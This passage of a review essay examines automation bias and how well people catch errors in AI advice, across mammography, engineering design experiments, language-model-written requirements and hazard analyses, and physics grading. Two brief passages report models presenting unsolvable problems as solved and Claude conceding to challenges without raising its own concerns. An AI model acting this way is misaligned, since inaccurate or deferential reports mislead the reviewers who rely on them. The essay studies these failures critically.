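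The pattern is suggestive, but the count is rough, because the subgroups add up to ten and the list of nine includes one study twice. The studies also differed in task as well as realism. Most of those that found the bias involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check than judgments about the present. A small study that finds no bias is also weak evidence that there is none. The mammography experiments are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they tested radiologists on an ordinary task for them and still found large effects. Professional motivation may reduce automation bias without removing it.

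Romeo and Conti's 35 experiments had 19,774 participants in total, and 11 of the experiments were in healthcare. Professional experience was the most consistent protection, and effort spent on checking also helped. Three of the studies found no general tendency to follow the machine. In one of these, on decisions about teachers' contracts, participants followed the algorithm mainly when its advice matched an ethnic stereotype they already held. An engineer might likewise accept a poor design because it resembles what the engineer expected to see, whether a person or an AI produced it.

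The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, refers to early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias (quoted in The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*). The report also lists human-in-the-loop frameworks among the ways to make society more resilient to AI failures, but finds little concrete evidence on whether most such measures work.

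Experience is the main protection against wrong advice, and using AI may erode it. The report also cites a colonoscopy study on this, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The comparison covers only three months on each side, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

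Doctors can still do better with AI overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with the standard two human readers. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Large benefits and large harms are compatible because they come from different cases. Suppose that a correct mark raises a reader's chance of finding a cancer by 10 percentage points, and that the AI's silence lowers it by 32 points, as in the Nottingham study. If the AI misses a share q of cancers, readers find more cancers with it as long as

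10(1 − q) > 32q,

which means that q must be below about 24%. The 10-point gain is only an assumption. With any such figures, though, the value of an assistant to a reviewer who tends to follow it depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong.

### What carries over to design review

A radiologist usually judges an image in seconds. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for images without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. An engineer can spend days on a design and check it with calculations, simulations and tests. Some of the experiments in Romeo and Conti's review suggest that more time and more checking help. People with less time to decide followed an AI's suggestion more closely, though they resisted it better on spatial reasoning problems. In a study of hiring decisions, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more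 accurate choices.

However, the chance to check helps only engineers who take it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a machine without checking easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A radiologist already has the evidence on the screen, but an engineer may have none until someone runs an analysis, and a report of a comfortable safety margin removes much of the reason to run one. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research which found that undue trust grows as checking becomes harder.

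Unlike mammograms, designs also have no single right answer. A radiologist who would have chosen category 2 and sees the AI suggest category 4 has an immediate reason to look again. An engineer who would have drawn a different bracket from the AI's learns very little from the difference, because both brackets may be sound. Sánchez makes the related point that a doctor can easily check a marked spot on a scan, but checking a diagnosis in a complex case takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. Checking whether a wall is thinner than the specification allows is like checking the marked spot, while deciding whether the listed loads cover everything the part will meet in service is closer to checking the complex diagnosis.

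Engineers may also be slower to learn how far to trust a tool. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before an independent study of 38,455 hospital stays showed that it missed two-thirds of cases. Sánchez explains that doctors saw the model's alerts one patient at a time and so could not judge its overall accuracy. Engineers also approve parts one at a time, and a crack from metal fatigue may take years to appear.

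The finding that most plausibly applies to design review is that experienced readers found far fewer cancers when the AI marked nothing. They coped fairly well when it marked something that was not there. Similarly, if a bracket's analysis omits a load case, the stress plot will show no red patch from that load for an engineer to question.

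## Engineers choosing between designs: the jet engine bracket and drone experiments

A few experiments in engineering resemble the ones on mammograms. The experiments in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) tested how people use an AI's advice about designs by showing them pairs of brackets from the GE challenge and telling them which one an AI preferred. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) tested how well people judge the designs themselves by asking them to pick the best of several AI-generated drones from pictures, performance data or both. Nearly all the participants were students.

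### Choosing between two brackets

Ninety people took part in the bracket experiments, 33 in August 2021 and 57 in November 2023. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics, but only five were working professionals. Each participant judged 30 pairs of brackets, which human entrants had designed for the GE challenge. The screen showed a 3D model of each bracket, an image of how it deformed under load, and a graph of its mass and maximum displacement (how far it moves under the worst load). In the second experiment, participants also saw how long each bracket would take to print in metal. Participants were paid for half an hour, which allowed a minute or less for each pair.

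The screen also showed which bracket the AI suggested, and participants knew the suggestion might be wrong. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, there was no real AI. Nandy and colleagues ranked 381 brackets from the challenge by simulated performance and took the suggestions from that ranking.

They ranked the brackets by repeated Pareto sorting. One bracket dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The brackets that no other bracket dominates form the first set. Removing them and repeating the search gives the second set, and so on until no brackets remain. Here are four imaginary brackets sorted on two measures, where lower is better for both:

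| Bracket | Mass | Displacement | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 kg | 0.9 mm | First |
| B | 0.8 kg | 0.4 mm | First |
| C | 0.9 kg | 0.6 mm | Second |
| D | 1.2 kg | 0.7 mm | Third |

A is the lightest and B moves the least, so no bracket dominates either of them. C is heavier than B and moves more, so it can be placed in a set only after B is removed. Likewise, D can be placed only after C is removed.

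The 381 brackets fell into 21 sets when compared on two measures and 11 when compared on three, because a bracket that is good at any one of three things is harder to dominate. Nandy and colleagues treated two brackets from the same set as equal. If the brackets were at least four sets apart, they treated the one from the earlier set as better. In nine of the 30 pairs, the brackets were equal and the AI's suggestion was arbitrary. In the other 21, the AI suggested the better bracket 15 times (71%).

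A bracket from an earlier set is not necessarily better on every measure. In the table, A ranks two sets above D, yet D moves less under load. An engineer who cares most about stiffness could reasonably choose D over A, but this scoring would count that choice as a mistake.

### Right, wrong and arbitrary suggestions

In the first experiment, the AI suggested the worse bracket in six of the 21 pairs. The median participant rejected five of those six wrong suggestions, a catch rate of 83%, and four of the 15 right ones, a false rejection rate of 27%. That makes 16 correct choices, only one more than a person would get by copying every suggestion.

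The bracket participants resisted wrong advice much better than even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, but their task was easier. With only two options, someone guessing at random rejects half of the wrong suggestions, and each rejection leaves them with the right answer. They could also read the mass and displacement off a graph, whereas a radiologist has to interpret an image.

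When the two brackets were equally good, the median participant took the AI's suggestion in seven of the nine pairs (78%). An arbitrary suggestion should match a person's own preference about half the time. Participants followed the AI most often when the brackets differed a lot in both mass and displacement, which made the trade-off hard to judge. When the brackets were nearly identical, the choices were closer to an even split.

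The suggested brackets may have been the more attractive ones, since everyone seems to have received the same suggestion for each pair. Nandy and colleagues checked whether people preferred stiffer brackets and found that most took the suggested bracket even when it was the one that moved more. A simple preference for stiffness is therefore unlikely to explain the choices, although nine pairs are too few to exclude other explanations.

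The effect disappeared in the second experiment, in which participants also had to consider printing time. They followed arbitrary suggestions 45% of the time, or 44% in the half of the group that also saw an example-based explanation. The explanation had no detectable effect on people's choices. Perhaps the third measure helped people decide for themselves when two brackets were close. One of the most accurate participants described comparing the brackets on all three measures and using the third to decide when the other two were similar.

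This difference between the experiments is somewhat uncertain. Nandy and colleagues repeated the analysis with looser definitions of a tie, treating brackets as equal if they were within 1% or 5% of each other. In the first experiment, people still preferred the arbitrary suggestions, though less strongly under the 5% definition. In the second, people followed the suggestion more than half the time under one definition and less than half under the other.

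The second experiment also did not repeat the gap between 83% and 73% among participants without the explanation. They chose correctly in 67% of the pairs with a wrong suggestion and 76% of those with a right one. Participants with the explanation again chose correctly in 83% and 73%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each person saw only six wrong suggestions, so the difference between 67% and 83% is one pair out of six.

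### What the regressions add

Medians like these ignore the fact that some pairs were harder than others. Nandy and colleagues therefore also fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the odds of a choice while allowing for differences between participants and between pairs. A coefficient b in such a model corresponds to a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−b)).

In the first experiment, a typical participant had an 83% probability of following a correct suggestion, 19% for a wrong one and 86% for an arbitrary one. These figures are for a typical pair of designs at the start of the session, with the suggestion on the right of the screen. The coefficient for following a correct suggestion was 1.59. It was 3.01 lower for a wrong suggestion and 0.23 higher for an arbitrary one. The difference between correct and arbitrary suggestions was far from significant (p = 0.64), so participants seem to have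 treated arbitrary suggestions much like correct ones.

On these estimates, people accepted 83% of right suggestions and rejected 81% of wrong ones, which is nearly the same accuracy. A separate regression also showed no significant difference in accuracy between pairs with right suggestions and pairs with wrong ones in either experiment. People may therefore have seemed good at spotting wrong suggestions in the first experiment because the six pairs with wrong suggestions, which were the same for every participant, were easier.

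In the second experiment, people's odds of following an arbitrary suggestion were about a third of their odds of following a correct one (coefficient −1.15). Their odds of choosing the suggested bracket were also more than twice as high when it was on the left of the screen (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.002), although its position had nothing to do with the quality of the design or the advice.

### Did participants trust the AI too little?

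Nandy and colleagues conclude that participants under-used the AI's advice when one bracket was better. On such pairs, the median participant followed 57% of the suggestions in the first experiment and 62% in the second, compared with an expected 71%. The researchers connect this with earlier research by Logg and colleagues, in which experts discounted an algorithm's advice and so made less accurate forecasts than non-experts.

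The comparison with 71% is too strict, though. A person who always chose the better bracket would agree with the AI 71% of the time, but a person who makes mistakes will usually agree less often, even without distrusting the AI. Suppose someone chooses correctly 76% of the time and never looks at the suggestions. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will agree with it in

0.76 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 0.29 ≈ 0.61

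of the pairs. This is close to both observed figures. Participants may have been ignoring the AI on these pairs, but the low agreement is not evidence that they were avoiding it.

Ignoring the AI may also have been sensible. In the same calculation, the person disagrees with the AI in 39% of the pairs and is right in about 56% of those disagreements. Someone who is slightly more accurate than the AI, and who sees only which design it chose, therefore does best to keep their own answer unless they can tell which of their own judgments are weak. One of the most accurate participants in the first experiment compared the ratio of the two masses with the ratio of the two displacements, and used the AI's suggestion only when the brackets were too close to choose between.

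This argument depends on how well participants would have done alone, but the experiments had no group without AI. If participants would have scored 76% alone, the suggestions made no difference on average. If they would have scored 65%, the suggestions helped, and participants should have deferred to the AI more often when they disagreed with it.

Participants do not seem to have rejected the AI's suggestions out of distrust. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, participants in the first experiment gave a median answer of 70%, almost exactly the true figure. They may have learned this from four practice pairs, in which the AI was right three times. People who rated their own knowledge of structural mechanics more highly did not choose more accurately.

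Participants often rejected a correct suggestion when the suggested bracket was lighter but moved more under load, and some explained that strength matters most in an aircraft part. Nandy and colleagues accept that an engineer might first make sure the part is strong enough and only then weigh the other measures equally. Their ranking gave all the measures equal weight throughout, so part of the 27% false rejection rate reflects a disagreement about priorities. In a real project, such a rejection could be a useful sign that the software has the wrong requirements.

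### Earlier experiments on trusses and drones

An earlier experiment from Carnegie Mellon University did record what people would have chosen alone. It gave 100 mechanical engineering students 30 problems each on trusses, which are frames made of straight bars. For each problem, students chose a change to improve the truss's strength-to-weight ratio, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final choice, and then learned whether that choice had helped. For half the students, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time for the last ten. The other half had the less accurate AI first.

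Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed the first 20 problems. On a scale from −100 to 100, the students' unaided choices scored an average of −36 in one group and −34 in the other, so only about a third of them were good. Most students therefore had good reason to accept the better AI's suggestions. But more competent students relied on the AI about as much as less competent ones, whether it was good or bad (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04). Competence was related to the final score only with the bad AI, and only modestly (a correlation of 0.33). Students with less confidence in themselves tended to rely more on the bad AI.

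Chong and colleagues say the students were overconfident. The students' average ratings of their own ability ranged from 0.39 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the paper gives their competence on the same scale as 0.17 to 0.18. But the competence figures contain an arithmetic error. Scores of −36 and −34 on a scale from −100 to 100 convert to 0.32 and 0.33. With the correct figures, the gap between rated ability and competence shrinks from 0.22–0.31 to 0.06–0.17. A student who rates their ability as neutral (0.5) also may not be claiming to get half the problems right.

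Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that students lost confidence in the AI when it did badly but did not gain confidence when it did well. Their confidence in themselves fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even when it improved. The university's summary of its wider research, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for an AI's poor performance and keep relying on it. An engineer in this position could accept bad designs without particularly trusting the AI.

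In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) measured whether help from a deep learning system improved human teams' finished designs. They changed the problem abruptly partway through. The AI helped low-performing teams at first, but it made high-performing teams do worse before and after the change.

Results with drones were more favourable. Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021), in *When faced with increasing complexity*, had students design drones alone or with an AI that recommended designs from a database of high performers. They analysed results from 37 students with AI and 33 without. The students worked through increasingly difficult sets of requirements in two 20-minute sessions. Song and colleagues scored each drone by multiplying its range, speed and payload, then dividing by its cost. Students with AI produced significantly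 better drones for the first three sets of requirements but not for the fourth, and nobody met any of the requirements in the fifth.

Song and colleagues interpret this as a smaller benefit from AI on very complex problems, but their figures give little support for that. The groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations on the third set and 0.68 on the fourth, so the AI may have helped just as much on the fourth. The fourth-set difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06) because fewer drones reached the fourth set.

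Later team experiments also had different results from Zhang and colleagues' study. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that teams with AI outperformed human-only teams on drone design and operations. In *Adaptation through communication*, teams of people and AI performed about as well as human teams after an unexpected change in the problem. The AI systems and tasks differed, so these studies don't give a single answer on whether AI helps design teams. The results also don't show how often teams caught the AI's errors, because a team can finish with a good design after rejecting good advice or accepting some bad advice.

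### Choosing a drone from pictures or data

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI generated drone designs but did not indicate which was best. The system, built by the research institute SRI International, assembled the drones from commercially available parts, and a simulator estimated how each would fly. The participants were 29 drone pilots and hobbyists and 127 students from a second-year engineering design course. The hobbyists were also students, at the same American university.

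Each participant worked on three design problems, with two, eight and 16 drones to choose from. In one problem, a fire department wanted a wildfire-monitoring drone that could hover for a long time and carry at least 10 kg. Participants made each choice three times, once from interactive 3D pictures, once from performance data and once from both. The data included hover time, maximum lift, speed and cost, shown in a table and a spider plot (a chart with one spoke for each measure).

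Xu and colleagues used a method called TOPSIS to decide which drone was best. It compares each drone with two hypothetical ones, one with the best value found on every measure and one with the worst. The winner is the drone closest to the first and furthest from the second. The table below shows how often participants chose the winner. The percentages are derived from the published test statistics, and the last column shows the rate expected from random guessing.

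| Participants | Drones to choose from | Pictures | Data | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 hobbyists | 2 | 14% | 93% | 59% | 50% |
| 29 hobbyists | 8 | 3% | 45% | 17% | 13% |
| 29 hobbyists | 16 | 0% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 127 students | 2 | 10% | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| 127 students | 8 | 1% | 47% | 34% | 13% |
| 127 students | 16 | 1% | 43% | 27% | 6% |

Data alone gave the best results in every row. Xu and colleagues measured the differences with Cohen's d, which here is the average change in accuracy divided by the standard deviation of that change across participants. By convention, values around 0.2 are small and values above 0.8 are large. The advantage of data over pictures was 1.92, 0.73 and 0.71 for the hobbyists with two, eight and 16 drones, and 2.31, 0.90 and 0.83 for the students. Data alone had a smaller advantage over data with pictures, at 0.71, 0.52 and 0.37 for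 the hobbyists and 0.63, 0.30 and 0.30 for the students. All these differences were statistically significant except the 0.37 for hobbyists with 16 drones (p = 0.057).

Unsurprisingly, people given performance data did better at choosing the drone with the best performance data. But adding a picture to the same data made them worse at it.

Accuracy also fell sharply when there were eight or 16 drones instead of two. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger sets exceeded what people can hold in working memory. But the problems contained different drones, and choosing between two is easier anyway. Among the students, accuracy with data alone fell only from 47% with eight drones to 43% with 16, so the number of options may matter less than how clearly one stands out.

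Experience with drones brought no visible advantage. The hobbyists did slightly worse than the other students in every row that included data, though there were only 29 of them. Since all the participants were students, the study provides little evidence about engineers who have spent years seeing which designs fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns of the same weakness in the wider field, where using lay people and crowd workers limits what researchers can learn about the people who will actually use a system. About a third of the studies it examined also used a simulated AI, as the bracket experiments did.

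### Were the pictures misleading?

With pictures alone, participants did far worse than they would have by guessing. The pictures must have made them less likely to choose the winning drones, because participants who learned nothing from them would have scored close to the figures in the last column.

Across the 26 drones in the three problems, people choosing from pictures picked conventional designs significantly more often than unusual ones (d = 1.46). Xu and colleagues define a conventional drone as one that is symmetrical around the centre, with the body and all the propellers at the same height. Symmetry on its own also affected people's choices (d = 0.87).

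The effect was clearest in the choice between two drones. One was a conventional six-propeller drone, and the other had four propellers at a different height from its body. The unusual one could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kg, compared with 212 seconds and 27 kg for the conventional one. It also cost $187 less and weighed only slightly more. Nearly everyone chose it when they saw only the data, but 55 of the 155 people who did so switched to the conventional drone when they saw both data and pictures.

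The same thing happened when participants chose among 16 drones. The share who chose a conventional six-propeller model rose from 9% when they had only data to 36% when they also had pictures. Those who switched to it included 21 of the 38 people who had previously chosen an asymmetrical drone and 14 of the 66 who had chosen the winner.

The best drone had an unusual shape in all three problems, so any preference for conventional shapes would lower people's scores. If the best drones had looked conventional, the same preference would have raised scores, and pictures might have appeared to help. The results therefore don't show that pictures generally make people worse at choosing designs. A fairer test would include equal numbers of conventional and unusual best designs.

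The choice of winner is also debatable, except in the problem with two drones. Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift and effective lift. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's mass, so lift counted almost twice. In the problem with 16 drones, the winner could lift 241 kg and hover for 238 seconds but cost $1,584. The conventional drone that got so many votes could lift 154 kg, hover for 194 seconds and cost $806. A customer who needed to carry 10 kg or so might well prefer it. Xu and colleagues also switched to TOPSIS for picking winners after collecting the data. With their first method, responses to the problems with eight and 16 drones had looked drastically different, an irregularity that disappeared with TOPSIS.

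None of this explains why people changed their minds when they saw the pictures, since the prices and performance figures were the same. The instructions may be one reason. Participants read that the simulator was the best in the business, but also that the designs might not work in real life and that they should consider factors it had left out. They seem to have chosen first from pictures alone, then from data alone, then from both. When they saw the same drones again with pictures added, some may have assumed that the pictures were supposed to affect their answer.

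Xu and colleagues recommend that designers work from numbers alone at first and see pictures only later, to avoid bias. Their own participants appear to have seen numbers first and then numbers with pictures, yet more than a third of those who had chosen the better of two drones still abandoned it.

Some participants raised reasonable points that the performance data did not cover. One thought that highly asymmetrical drones would be harder and more expensive to maintain because they need specialised parts, and another thought symmetrical ones would be easier to manufacture. A third ruled out three asymmetrical drones because of symmetry's supposed effect on hover time, although the simulator had already calculated hover time. A fourth accepted that one drone had the best statistics but doubted that it would work in real life.

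The study's results don't establish whether that doubt was justified, because nobody built or flew the drones, and the ground truth came from the same simulated figures that participants saw. If a picture had revealed an arm too weak to survive a crosswind, but the simulator had ignored it, a participant who rejected the drone for that reason would have lost a point. This is exactly the kind of fault that McClelland wants a human eye to catch. Participants could score points only by agreeing with the simulator, so the results give no catch rate for flaws that the simulator missed.

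## Requirements, hazard analyses and calculations written by language models

The students who judged brackets and drones got performance figures from a simulation. A language model that writes a requirement or a hazard analysis also supplies the figures in it, so the reviewer has to work out whether they have any basis.

### Documents that read like an expert's

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written documents with an expert team's documents for Bulldog, a fictional unmanned military vehicle. Faculty at the US Defense Acquisition University invented it to teach systems engineering, which includes turning a loosely stated need into requirements for a complex system. The researchers split the experts' documents into 52 short passages and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude to write each one from a description of the vehicle and a specific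 request, such as for a unit cost target.

They first measured resemblance with MAUVE, an algorithm that compares the statistical patterns of machine-written and human text. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. No model scored above 0.0003 with the first two versions of the prompts. With the third, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. The main change in the third version was a limit on the length of each answer. A word limit adds no engineering knowledge, so a high score is very weak evidence that the content is right.

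Topcu and colleagues therefore had people examine the highest-scoring set, Claude's answers to the third version, where any serious faults would be ones the automatic measure could not detect. Two coders with different backgrounds independently compared the answers with the experts' passages, and a third person combined their notes into three failure modes.

The coders called one of these premature requirements definition. The passages came from a document that describes what users need, which engineers write before they set detailed requirements. Under "Environmental", the experts wrote that the vehicle must comply with US environmental regulations and international treaties. Claude wrote that it must operate between −20 and +60 °C and withstand sandstorms, snow and "adverse weather", but gave no source for the temperatures and didn't define adverse weather. More than half of the answers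 to 35 similar requests contained unsupported requirements like these. The request in this example was ambiguous, though, and an engineer might also have taken "Environmental" to mean the weather.

Another failure mode was unsubstantiated estimates. Claude gave a maximum cost of $383 million per vehicle, while the experts had allowed $0.6 million. It then estimated that buying and running the whole fleet would cost $25 million, while the experts' figure was $3.5 billion. A reviewer who saw both of Claude's figures would notice that one vehicle cost 15 times as much as the fleet. Someone who saw only the fleet figure might not realize it was wrong, because it came with the fiscal years and technical terms that an expert would use. Claude answered each request separately, so it had no chance to make the two figures agree. It also had no data to calculate either figure from, and Topcu and colleagues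 thought it should have warned the user.

The last was a tendency to overspecify. For troop protection, the experts required the vehicle to detect more than 95% of mines. Claude's version required it to prevent or reduce losses of soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from enemy attack, natural disasters and disease. No test could show that a vehicle meets such a requirement.

Newer models had already replaced these when the study appeared. The coders knew that an AI had written the answers and treated the experts' version as correct, so they were not looking for the same faults in human work. The study also did not measure how many of the faults a reviewer would notice without an expert version for comparison.

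*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes models that identify a problem as unsolvable but still present it as solved. A reviewer who reads only the final answer would miss the warning.

A recommendation can also be feasible but unsuitable. *Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025) describes a survey in which the software company Autodesk and three universities collected more than 10,000 responses from design professionals about which materials they would use in various products. Language models given the same scenarios often suggested workable materials, but they favoured titanium and composites even for cheap, mass-produced goods. There is often no single right material, so the survey measures what professionals prefer, not which answers are correct. Still, a titanium part could pass every strength check, and a reviewer would have to consider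 cost to find the problem.

The same group asked models 1,451 questions about the rules for a student racing-car competition. The models were fairly good at finding a stated rule and worse when the answer depended on combining several rules. A reviewer can easily look up a single rule, so the models' errors were concentrated in answers that take more work to check.

### Hazards missing from the list

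A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt someone and rates each one. *SAFARI* (2026) tested language models on hazard analyses for cars and found two recurring errors. The models often described a malfunction but left out circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend or a slippery road. They also misjudged controllability, meaning how well the driver could avoid the harm.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, engineers use a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability ratings to look up a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, rating controllability one step too favourably lowers the level from D to C, and a reviewer who checks only the lookup will not catch the mistake.

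*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites several studies of how often language models' output needs correcting. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models generated for industrial processes were valid. Siddique is more concerned about hazards that the AI leaves out, because its list may stop engineers from thinking of them. For example, if an AI lists collisions and mechanical failures for a care robot, the engineer reviewing the list might never consider how a person with dementia would react to the robot. Nobody can confirm before the robot is in use that the list is complete, so the missing hazard would be hard to notice.

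Siddique turns the argument into a simple model. Suppose an AI finds a share a of the hazards, and an engineer working alone would find a share h. The engineer reviews the AI's list, keeps every real hazard on it and looks for others, but retains only a fraction s of their usual ability to find them. Together they find

a + (1 − a) × s × h

of the hazards. Siddique's example sets a at 65% and h at 85%, and builds s from four effects that multiply together.

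| Effect added | Assumed factor | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94.8% |
| The AI's list narrows the kinds of hazard the engineer considers | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Checking the list takes effort away from searching | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| The engineer drops some hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Managers allow less time because the AI is fast | 0.6 | 68.0% |

With all four effects, s is about 0.10, and the engineer and AI together find 17 percentage points fewer hazards than the engineer would alone. The model also gives the lowest a at which the AI does no harm:

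a = h(1 − s) / (1 − sh).

Siddique puts this threshold at 74%, but the formula gives 84% for the same numbers. An AI that found 74% would bring the total to only 76%.

Siddique also compares three other ways of working. The model predicts that 88% of hazards are found if engineers and the AI work separately and then merge their lists, 90% if the engineer writes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps, and 84% if the AI only helps with formatting and cross-references.

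These comparisons are uneven because the 88% is for three engineers and the 68% is for one. Without the AI, the same formula gives three engineers 87.8%, so the AI adds almost nothing. For one engineer with the AI, it gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the engineer finds alone. That cannot be right if the merged list keeps everything the engineer found. This happens because the formula subtracts blind spots that the engineer and the AI share, while the 85% baseline does not subtract them.

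The 90% figure assumes that the engineer has as much time as before. If managers cut that time as much as in the first example, the figure falls to 67%, no better than reviewing the AI's list. Siddique says that time pressure applies to this way of working too, but leaves it out of the formula.

Nobody has tested the model on safety engineers. Siddique calls the factors illustrative and asks for controlled experiments to measure them. The largest effect depends on assuming that an engineer who spends 30% of their effort searching finds 30% of the hazards they would find with full effort. If searching has diminishing returns, as in the exponential model of checking calculations, they would find about half of them.

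In the Nottingham mammography study, readers kept about 55% of their usual sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed. If s were 0.55 instead of 0.10, the engineer and AI together would find 81% of the hazards, slightly fewer than the engineer alone. The AI would do no harm if it found at least 72% of them. Reading scans is a different task, but this rough comparison suggests that the direction of Siddique's result is plausible and that its size may be exaggerated.

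### A particle detector designed in dialogue

A reviewer may do better by questioning the AI than by reading a finished document. In April 2026 a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California discussed a detector for the FCC-ee, a proposed particle collider near Geneva, with Claude. Claude first proposed a complete design without guidance, and the physicist's questions then led to changes in several of the design's main parts (Young, 2026, *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee*).

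One change was to the detector's outer layers, which identify particles called muons. Claude had chosen a gas-based technology that locates a particle to within about 0.1 mm and can handle millions of hits per square centimetre each second. At the FCC-ee, these layers need a precision of only about 1 cm and should receive a few hits per square centimetre each second. Young proposed plastic bars that emit light when a particle passes through them, which would avoid maintaining a gas system for 15 years. Like the titanium parts, Claude's choice met the performance requirements, so a check against them would not have ruled it out.

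Young also corrected an error of a factor of two. A particle crossing the tracking chamber knocks loose clusters of electrons, which drift to a wire. Counting the clusters helps to identify the particle, provided the electronics can tell one arrival from the next. Claude had overlooked that clusters from both sides of the wire arrive over the same period, which doubles the arrival rate and requires faster electronics. Young had to press the point before Claude accepted it.

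Young also found a circular argument in Claude's plan for measuring luminosity, or how intensely the beams collide. A monitor near the beam counts electrons and positrons that scatter at small angles. The count depends on both the luminosity and the range of angles that the monitor covers. To measure luminosity to one part in 10,000, physicists must know the position of the monitor's inner edge to within 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre. Claude suggested using the same counts to check whether that edge had moved. But the count would rise if either the luminosity increased or the monitor covered more angles, so it could not show on its own whether the edge had moved. Young's solution was to track the monitor's position with separate sensors.

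Rechecking Claude's arithmetic would not have exposed the circular argument or the unsuitable muon technology. The study therefore shows that an expert can catch errors of reasoning and judgment in dialogue. It gives no catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the design contained. Young observes that Claude rarely raised concerns about parts of the design that nobody questioned. Claude usually conceded when challenged, so its agreement was weak evidence that a correction was right.

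Later editing revealed inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims, and at least one consequential error remains in the published text. To estimate how well a second method could monitor luminosity, the text multiplies a cross-section of 10 to 20 nanobarns by a luminosity of 2 × 10³⁶ per square centimetre per second and gives the result as 20 to 40 events per second. A nanobarn is 10⁻³³ square centimetres, so the correct rate is 20,000 to 40,000 events per second.

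The text concludes from the lower rate that the method could not reach a precision of one part in 100,000 in a practical time. At the correct rate, the method would collect enough events in about three to six days, though other sources of error might still limit its precision. Elsewhere, the text gives a total event rate of about 100,000 per second at the same beam energy, which could have alerted a reader to the error. Claude drafted most of the text and Young reviewed it, so either could have introduced the error.

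### How many errors reviewers miss

No published experiment seems to have tested practising engineers on AI-written requirements or hazard analyses with a known number of errors. The closest study I found is from education. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points on the rating scale and 55% of those off by four.

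If engineers performed the same way on 100 AI-written hazard entries, half of them flawed, they would accept 28 flawed entries and 45 sound ones, so about 38% of the accepted entries would be flawed. Engineers might do better because they can often check a figure by calculation, but checking each entry, even perfectly, would not reveal hazards missing from the list.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

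Reviewers can also reject AI calculations that are correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the researchers had at first marked several of those 49 wrong. When they asked the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case.

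Chandra and colleagues do not say how many answers this affected, so the study gives no false rejection rate. They found the mistakes because the answers disagreed, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake that Astra and an expert both made.

A larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), shows that many things can go wrong with an answer key. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by AI models on six sets of physics problems and found that only 19 were real. In 95 cases the grader had marked a correct answer wrong. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same value.

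In the other 194 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty. One question about a magnetic system left out a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four. The model was not necessarily right in these cases, since a badly posed question may have no single right answer. For four of the six sets, the audit covered only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Such questions are more likely to be faulty, so the proportions don't apply to physics problems in general. But experts had written many of the faulty questions, including those in Humanity's Last Exam, where the physicists attributed 86 of 98 apparent errors to the question or its reference answer.

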